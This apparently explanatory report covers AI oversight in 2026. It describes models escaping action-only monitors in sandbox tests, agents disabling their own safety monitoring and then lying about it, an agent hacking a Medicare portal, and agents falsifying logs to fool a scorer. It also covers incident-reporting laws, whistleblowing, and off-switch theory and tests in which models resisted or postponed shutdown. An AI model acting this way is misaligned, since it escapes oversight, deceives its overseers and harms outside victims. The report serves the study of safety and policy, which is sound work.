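AISI also tested a monitor that reads only actions. AISI told models to try to leave a simulated sandbox, and in the weakest version, Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of its attempts. The rate was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for an unidentified newer model that AISI calls DERWENT.

The 45% comes from AISI's tests of a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and it excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to take part. The model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

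Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested, which makes all these measurements harder to interpret. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment test in 96% of cases. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test will make its developer too confident. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity linked to this suspicion in Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was very low, but thought that test awareness might have weakened Anthropic's evidence. It said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

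Constant suspicion of being watched could even be useful, because it gives a model a reason to behave. A model is more dangerous if it can tell a test from real work. The 96% figure would be more informative next to the same figure for ordinary use.

A belief that nothing is real can't explain all the misbehaviour, either. Anthropic edited the transcript of one of its hacking incidents to add stronger hints that the targets were real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely, but still attacked the targets.

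Agents may also interfere with the monitor itself. On 20 October 2026 OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the agents might just have been too persistent, with no harmful intent, but said it had no satisfying explanation. The motive makes little difference to detection, because a monitor weakened for harmless reasons will also miss the next agent's attack. US rules require a nuclear reactor's protection system to be separate from its ordinary controls for much the same reason. By contrast, Anthropic acknowledged in its August report that there were simple ways to disable its own monitoring.

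Tools that read a model's internal activity are attractive because they don't depend on what the model writes. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on them. But on 3 December Jack Lindsey, of the Anthropic team that studies how models work inside, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. If written reasoning stops being dependable evidence before they improve, companies will have to rely mainly on monitoring actions, a kind of monitoring that Mythos 5.2 escaped in 45% of its attempts.

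## How incidents are reported inside companies and to governments

A monitor's alert helps only if somebody recognises it as serious and passes it to a person who can act. OpenAI employees saw parts of the problem in May and June 2026, but testing continued. The people at risk often work outside the company, and they won't know to change their passwords or repair their servers until somebody tells them.

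There are four ways to report an incident. Staff can escalate it to managers who have the authority to stop the system. The company can notify the victims. It can report to a regulator, who may notice that several companies have the same problem. It can also tell the public, including other developers. Anthropic searched its own records and found its models' break-ins only after OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

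A company can be quick to disclose an incident publicly but slow to notify a government. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident a day after linking its agents to it. A few weeks later, it found a different break-in and took about a month to tell the government concerned.

### The Australian Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and it had already failed to get non-public data from another government body. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct much of what followed. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a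 Medicare portal in June* (2026) collects further dates from press reports.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia reads the e-mail | 84 |
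| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability and tells the national signals intelligence agency | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office knows | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | The public knows | 97 |

The damage seems to have been small. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent read some non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). His main complaint was about the delay (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

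OpenAI failed to detect the breach for 54 days, and found it only when it went back through billions of training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack. It then didn't tell the agency for another 29 days. OpenAI says it wanted to give a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and it accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. During those 29 days the agency didn't know about the flaw in its server, so anyone else who found it could have used it too. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, didn't mention the breach when they met earlier in September.

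The Australian side also lost time. OpenAI had e-mailed an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, so the message waited about 35 hours. It then took more than a week to reach the prime minister's office. A company that has broken into a government system should probably report it by phone, and agencies can make this easier by publishing a number that staff answer at all hours.

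### What three US states require

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, already requires developers to report some incidents. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, are similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027.

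All three laws define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. It has to be one of these:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. Developers lose control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to elicit such deception doesn't count.

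A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

The Medicare breach fits none of the four descriptions, at least on the published facts. Nobody was hurt, and no one has reported that the agent deceived OpenAI. The Hugging Face attack might fit the fourth, because agents falsified records of their own actions to fool an automated scorer. The test measured hacking ability, so OpenAI couldn't easily argue that it was designed to elicit deception. But OpenAI could argue that the deception didn't materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, and the developer judges this first.

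California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, starting when the developer has learned facts sufficient to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. That wording is better suited to a company where junior staff know the facts but nobody senior has drawn the conclusion, though it doesn't help if nobody has noticed anything. If a developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require it to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

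The reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, and in Illinois to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can fine up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million face these fines, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

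The laws also keep the reports out of public records. Each state will publish only anonymised totals once a year, beginning in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The laws don't require a developer to tell the victims. If the Medicare breach had counted as an incident, OpenAI would have had to tell an emergency office in California by 27 August. That office may forward reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the US government, but the law doesn't mention foreign governments.

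These laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California and Illinois encourage but do not require developers to report incidents with other models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year used less computing power than this, including some that advanced the frontier. Incidents with those models may therefore fall outside all three laws. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the definition of the models covered.

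### Unreleased models and near misses

The most serious known incidents of 2026 involved models in testing and did little lasting damage. A reporting law that covered only released models or only actual harm would not have applied to them.

The state laws cover unreleased models. They define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, whether or not it has been released, and the reporting form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But the laws mostly don't cover near misses, because only the deception category applies before anyone has been harmed.

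In the European Union, harm doesn't have to be as severe to be reportable. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Under the Act, serious incidents are those that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental-rights law.

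The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines for a first report. Companies have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying out its own weights), ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026).

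However, these duties may not have applied to the model most responsible for the July attack. The Next Web reports that they apply once a company places a model on the market. Nearly all the agents involved ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model. Another Next Web article, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026), says that the Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and that some lawyers rely on that exemption.

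The argument is strong for the research model on its own, but weaker for the incident as a whole. The remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. If OpenAI offered that model in Europe, its part in the attack could have triggered a duty to report even if the research model's part didn't. The Act's preamble also describes the exception for a company's own models as covering "purely internal processes" that don't affect people's rights, and a break-in at another company is hard to describe as purely internal. In the argument's favor, the Act's exclusion of "testing in real-world conditions" from the research exemption probably doesn't cover an accidental escape, because the Act uses that phrase for planned trials.

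The Commission may soon have to take a position. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December 2026. Whatever the Commission decides about July, a rule that applies only after a model's release doesn't cover the period when only the developer can see what the model is doing.

### Proposed federal duties

Congress is considering a bill that would cover both unreleased models and near misses. Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, in the U.S. House of Representatives on 25 June 2026, about two weeks before agents breached Hugging Face. Developers of models that the Department of Commerce designates as risky would have to tell the department within seven days if a model tries to evade oversight, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems, whether or not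 it succeeds.

Under that bill, OpenAI might have owed the government a report by 2 June. Around 26 May, 46 days before the breach, an internal team had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI could have argued that one team's knowledge isn't the company's knowledge. It could also have cited the bill's exemption for some behaviour in tests, but the exemption covers only behaviour that a test was designed to elicit, and OpenAI hadn't designed its test to let agents onto the internet.

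The bill has a separate clause for near misses, in which serious harm was reasonably likely and only luck or another factor unrelated to the developer's safeguards, such as a third party's conduct, prevented it. That could cover the Hugging Face incident, where the company's own defenders locked the agents out. A developer would still have to judge whether the harm could have threatened national security or public safety.

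Fines could reach $2 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately, so a report filed 22 days late could cost a company $44 million. In exchange, the government couldn't use a report to regulate or punish the company that submitted it, except for breaking the reporting rules. Prosecutors could still use evidence they obtained independently. This protection would make honest reporting less risky for companies, but officials who learned of a dangerous practice from a report might need separate evidence before they could penalise it.

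Another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would create a national standard that includes reporting of potential catastrophic-risk incidents, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

| Rule | Deadline | Recipient | Largest fine | Unreleased models | Near misses |
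|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million | Yes | Only deception of the developer |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million | Yes | Only deception of the developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | Yes | Only deception of the developer |
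| EU AI Act and Code | 2 to 15 days | AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Disputed | Mostly no |
| H.R. 9477 (proposed) | 7 days | Department of Commerce | $2 million per day | Yes, apart from some tests | Yes |

### What companies choose to publish

Most of what the public knows about misbehaving agents comes from voluntary disclosure. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). OpenAI disclosed more than the law required, and other developers can use these cases to check their own systems for similar behavior.

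But nobody outside OpenAI can tell what share of its incidents the 19 represent. The cluster in May and June could mean that its agents behaved worse then or that its reviewers searched those months more carefully. A company that looks harder will find more incidents and, if it publishes them, will appear more dangerous than a competitor that didn't look.

An outside group can collect cases from several companies, but only if they cooperate. In May 2026 METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information.

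Voluntary accounts also tend to leave out whatever would embarrass the company. OpenAI's technical report on the July attack doesn't explain why staff let the test continue. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish agents' records, including what engineers asked for and what the agents did. Those records would show much more than a summary. Attackers, or future models, could also learn from them how the agents got in, so a regulator might have to read the sensitive parts in private.

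### How aviation collects near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their approach clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

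The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports.

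A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report describing what went wrong. Expert analysts read it and may call the reporter with questions. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or others who can fix it. NASA then removes names and other identifying details and adds the report to a public database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA can still record the violation. The protection doesn't extend to crimes or accidents.

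Some of this would work well for AI. An engineer who saw agents using a forbidden message board could report it in a few paragraphs without first persuading a manager. An outside analyst who received similar reports from two companies could warn the rest. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a similar proposal for a voluntary programme and national database for AI flaws and failures. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would run it and could fill NASA's role, because it sets standards and doesn't punish companies.

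Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation. Thousands of crews fly the same types of aircraft, but only a few companies train frontier models, and a description of an unusual test could identify both the company and the engineer. The programme might have to send warnings privately to other developers and publish very little. It would also need to protect individual employees. H.R. 9477 restricts how the government can use a report against the developer, but that restriction wouldn't protect an engineer whose employer doesn't want the report sent.

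Even a good reporting programme can collect only incidents that somebody has noticed. A pilot usually knows when the plane has nearly hit a mountain, but Anthropic's engineers couldn't have reported their models' break-ins before the company searched its records.

### Who investigates the cause

An incident report usually comes within days and describes what happened. Finding out why a model misbehaved takes longer, and a company that doesn't know the cause may fix the wrong thing, as OpenAI did in early July.

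After the Hugging Face attack, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to check whether particular training runs rewarded the misbehaviour, whether copies of the model colluded, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fix addresses the cause.

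Investigating an incident fully requires far more access than companies normally give. Investigators would need to run the models themselves and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. In the most thorough version, they would remove parts of the training data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests first publishing basic facts from a narrower one.

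METR would be an obvious candidate for this work, so it has a stake in the proposal. But the limits OpenAI set on METR's review of the July attack still support the proposal. After a US plane crash, by contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates, and the airline doesn't choose the investigators or set their questions.

The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are a smaller step. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the law as the first to mandate independent audits of frontier models. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs and may not have any financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, but the developer selects and pays the auditor. The audit checks whether the company has followed the law and its own published safety framework. That could reveal a badly run incident team, but it wouldn't necessarily explain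 why a model attacked somebody.

### Whether employees can speak

If managers ignore a warning, an employee may be the only person who can take it further. California and Illinois forbid developers to retaliate against staff responsible for handling critical safety risks for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee in California shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. New York's act has no whistleblower section of its own.

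California and Illinois also require large developers to let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. The employee gets monthly updates, but the company has to share the concerns with its directors and officers only once a quarter. A quarterly schedule may be fast enough for concerns about a bad policy, but it could easily have been too slow to prevent the Hugging Face breach.

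Both laws limit who can receive a protected report. In California, an employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Illinois adds its emergency management agency. Neither list includes an outside evaluator such as METR, even though evaluators may understand the evidence better than an attorney general's office.

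That omission became more important on 9 October 2026, when OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

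The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, including details that would help somebody steal a model or repeat an attack. But the remaining staff have the same incomplete information as everyone else, and they have to decide what they can safely tell an evaluator. An engineer who isn't sure what is allowed will probably say less, even if OpenAI's account is accurate. California's law partly accounts for this problem by requiring a judge who is deciding whether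 to grant a whistleblower temporary protection to consider the chilling effect on colleagues. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing its rules on what employees may tell evaluators and letting METR confirm that it receives what those rules allow.

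## Whether an AI system would let itself be shut down

If a warning gets through and the company decides to stop the system, some methods, such as cutting the power to its machines, don't need the system's cooperation. But a capable system with a reason to avoid shutdown could act long before anyone gave the order, for instance by hiding its misbehaviour or persuading its operators that nothing was wrong. Resistance could therefore weaken the earlier premises as well as the fifth.

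### Why almost any goal is a reason to stay on

In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that self-preservation helps with almost any goal, so a capable system would probably adopt it as a subgoal even if nobody built it in. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sums up the argument with a line from co-author Stuart Russell: you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Even with no fear of death, the robot has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't finish its task afterward.

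The argument that an AI system would resist shutdown needs several premises. The system has to choose its actions by how well they serve a goal. It has to know that people might switch it off and that it could act to prevent this, which rules out most ordinary software. It also has to judge resistance worthwhile, since a system that expects to fail has little reason to try. Nothing else it values can outweigh the goal.

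In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown this last premise to be true. He points out that a system may have many goals at once, including respect for what people want, and that staying on could serve one goal while damaging another. He adds that an existential catastrophe would ruin most goals, so a system with fairly ordinary goals would have a reason to accept shutdown if its actions were about to cause such a catastrophe.

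That reply works only if the system agrees that it is dangerous. The detect-and-stop assumption requires systems to stop much earlier, when their operators only suspect a danger and the systems may disagree. A system could care about people and still resist because it was sure its operators had misread the situation.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to formalise the argument mathematically in 2023. They assumed that training fixes a system's goals only in the situations it has encountered, and that every set of goals consistent with its training is equally likely. In a new situation where shutdown is one option among many, most of those sets of goals favour some other option. Thorstad objects that AI systems generalise better than this. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never encountered one before. He seems right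 that the sets of goals are not equally likely, but we can't infer from his objection what a given model has learned about shutdown.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied the problem as a game between a human and a robot. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is. The robot moves first. It can act without asking the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

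Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. The robot knows these odds, and the human knows which case is real.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.7) | If the action is bad (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a perfect judge | +10 | 0 | 7 |

Acting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because the human blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. The robot therefore leaves the off switch alone because waiting has the higher expected value, without any rule telling it to obey.

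Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 20 × *e* = 7 − 13*e*.

This is more than 1 as long as *e* is below 6/13, or about 0.46. Even a rather poor judge is worth consulting, provided that the robot has real doubts. The picture changes as the robot becomes more confident:

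| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Waiting beats acting if the human errs less often than |
|---|---|
| 70% | 46% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 99% | 2% |
| 100% | Never |

A robot that is certain its action is worth 10 expects 10 from acting and 10 × (1 − *e*) from waiting for a human's decision, where *e* is the chance that the human wrongly stops it. Waiting is as good as acting if the human never errs, and worse otherwise. The robot makes this comparison using its own beliefs, whether or not they are right, so the robot that people most need to stop, one that is certain and mistaken, will bypass the human.

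In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a human whose reasoning is limited, and they also conclude that a system leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from, so a designer can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible. A machine also shouldn't always defer. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't give the child an off switch.

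In the game, the robot can learn what people want only from the human's decision, but a real system might have other ways to learn this. It could then have a reason to disable the switch first, find out more, and decide for itself.

The most generous assumption is that the robot already wants what is best for the human. Developers don't know how to guarantee this in today's models. They also don't write a goal into a model with a probability attached, so they can't directly set the model's uncertainty about its goal to a safe level.

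### What accepting correction would require

A year before the off-switch game, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford, looked for a system that would accept correction even if its makers had given it the wrong goal. Their paper, *Corrigibility*, calls such a system corrigible. It must tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to change it or turn it off, and it must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must also preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds other systems.

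Penalising the system for deceiving people or blocking its off switch would leave its original reason to resist in place, so it would look for a form of deception that the penalty didn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare this to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. They would rather have a system that never looks for a way around its makers, even if they expect it wouldn't find one.

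Rewarding the system for shutting down creates a different problem, because the reward has to match what the system expects to earn by continuing its work. Suppose it expects 10 points from continuing. If shutdown earns it 5 points, it has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the shutdown button. If shutdown earns it 15, it has a reason to get somebody to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only while the system still expects 10 points from its work.

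A more careful version adjusts the reward continuously. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first hint of defection, and considers making the AI indifferent to what that person does. Soares and colleagues developed a version in which a shutdown always gives the system as much reward as it would have expected if nobody had pressed the shutdown button. They proved that such a system wouldn't give up even the smallest amount of reward to make a button press more or less likely.

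Unfortunately, a system that is compensated for whatever it loses in a shutdown also wouldn't make the slightest effort to keep shutdown working. If it wrote software to control heavy machinery, it would leave out the stop function whenever that saved it any work.

The compensation also rewards cheating. Suppose the system gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, so it expects 5 points if it only watches. If it arranges for the shutdown button to be pressed whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, and the average score without a press is 10. The compensation for a press then rises to 10 as well, so the system expects 10 points however the coin lands. It therefore has a reason to cause its own shutdown after any bad news.

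Making a system uncertain doesn't necessarily make it accept shutdown. Soares and colleagues imagine a system that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction and is unsure what satisfies them. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. The system is unsure only about how to meet its objective, which its makers got wrong. Soares and colleagues concluded in 2015 that nobody had solved even this simplified problem.

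### Thornley's proposal and its cost

In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues for a narrower solution than full alignment. He grants that a system that always did what people wanted would shut down when they wanted. But he thinks developers might fail to build one, and that without a much better understanding of models' inner workings, they would find it hard to tell whether they had succeeded.

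He also proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent will try to prevent its off switch from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press to what it expects after one. One assumption is that the agent cares only about results, so tampering with the switch doesn't matter to it in itself. Thorstad questions this with the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the street but drops it when told to. An agent that respected people's wishes might likewise prefer to keep working until somebody asked it to stop. The request would also be evidence that something was wrong, as in the off-switch game. Neither the theorem nor the objection establishes whether training produces an agent like the dog.

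Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes of the same length. Given five moves, such an agent would rather collect three coins than two. But it would have no preference between three coins in five moves and one coin in two moves, so it would have no reason to prolong its operation. In 2026 Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents this way on small grid-based games. The agents learned to choose almost evenly between long and short games while playing nearly as well as possible within each.

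Thorstad mainly objects that this gives up too much performance. In one of his examples, an agent collecting coins has two moves but can gain three more by stepping on a button that delays shutdown. An ordinary agent learns to step on the button and collect every coin. Thornley's agent steps on it only about half the time, and would do so no more often even if the extra moves were worth a thousand coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness leaves out this loss.

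How much the objection matters depends on the work. During an emergency, an operator wants an agent that makes no effort to keep itself running. But AI companies now compete on long tasks, and a developer would have to accept worse performance on them every day for protection it might rarely need. A competitor that skipped the training would have the better product.

### Palisade's shutdown tests

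For a long time the argument was only theoretical. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested whether existing models would resist being shut down. According to Thorstad, they gave thirteen leading models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems.

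OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. This isn't very surprising, because the researchers had told them to finish the problems and hadn't yet told them to accept a shutdown. When told to comply, GPT-5 resisted in 0% of runs and o3 in 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Grok 4's rate fell only to 67% when the researchers clarified that it should shut down even if this interrupted its work. It fell to 2% when they said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

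Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought ambiguous instructions could explain most of this. The models had two conflicting orders, and nobody had said clearly which came first. In the DeepMind team's version of the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro went straight to the shutdown in 7% of runs with the basic instructions and in 84% when told in advance to allow it. When the team also said that shutdown took priority and explained how to let it happen, the model complied in all 1,000 runs, even when told that it would be wiped and replaced. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time with the clearer instructions.

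The two groups disagree less than this suggests. A Palisade researcher replied that the group had never claimed to have found a survival drive, and agreed that the models were largely trying to complete their task. He pointed out that instructing models to prioritise shutdown hadn't eliminated resistance in every model Palisade tested. He also argued that researchers who search long enough can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour, but that doing so doesn't show how the model would behave under other prompts.

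The DeepMind result is good evidence against a survival instinct, but it doesn't refute the coffee argument, in which the robot resists shutdown only because it has a job to finish. A more useful question is how reliably a clear instruction to allow shutdown can override the job. If one sentence always worked, developers could put it in every prompt. This is less reassuring if the goal comes from training, because the model may then treat the instruction as another obstacle.

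Thorstad adds that the models were tested on a single kind of task in which resistance harmed nobody, and that most of the stubborn resistance came from one model, Grok 4. Those are fair reasons not to predict a catastrophe from the results. But a company running Grok 4 in 2025 would have had little reason to be reassured by how the other twelve models behaved.

### Results from 2026 models

Newer models mostly do better. In *ShutdownMod* (October 2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues ran 63,000 shutdown tests on seven models. They cut off recordings of agents at work and inserted one of six requests to stop. The requests included a plain "Stop now, please", a notice that someone had cancelled the task, and a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. The researchers then recorded whether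 it stopped.

They also ran a smaller set of tests without signatures, and another in which they hid a fake shutdown request in a file or database the agent was reading. The right response to the fake request was to keep working.

| Model | Ignored or refused a signed request, command-line tasks | Same tasks, no signature | Ignored or refused a signed request, real developers' sessions | Stopped for a fake request |
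|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 6.1% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 1.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 1.8% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 0% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 0% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 almost always obeyed a signed request but ignored or refused nearly a quarter of the unsigned ones. Some of this behaviour may be reasonable, because an attacker could switch off a model that stops for any text claiming to come from its operator, as the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest. A company that wants its agents to stop on command should therefore give them a way to recognise a genuine command before it needs to stop them.

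Signatures didn't prevent every failure. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had verified that the request was genuine. Kimi K3 verified one scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had finished a fix but hadn't submitted it. On another occasion it treated the budget warning as a reason to apply its fix quickly. In the command-line tasks, models expressed doubt that the request was real in 39% of the failures and put the task first in 22%.

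In 77% of the failures in the tests without signatures, the agent kept working without refusing or asking for a delay. A monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed these cases. The operator would have noticed them only by checking whether the agent had stopped.

In the developers' sessions, four models had no failures in 3,000 tests each. Even if those tests were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, or 1,000 sessions in a million. The real uncertainty is larger because the tests reused the same 50 sessions. Such a rate hardly matters for a single harmless agent, but it matters more when a company has to stop every copy of a model.

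The tests also define success narrowly. Biyani and colleagues recorded the model's reply to one request and blocked the commands it proposed. They didn't check whether a real process ended and stayed ended. All the tasks involved software, and the tests predate the models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November.

### Models that protect other models

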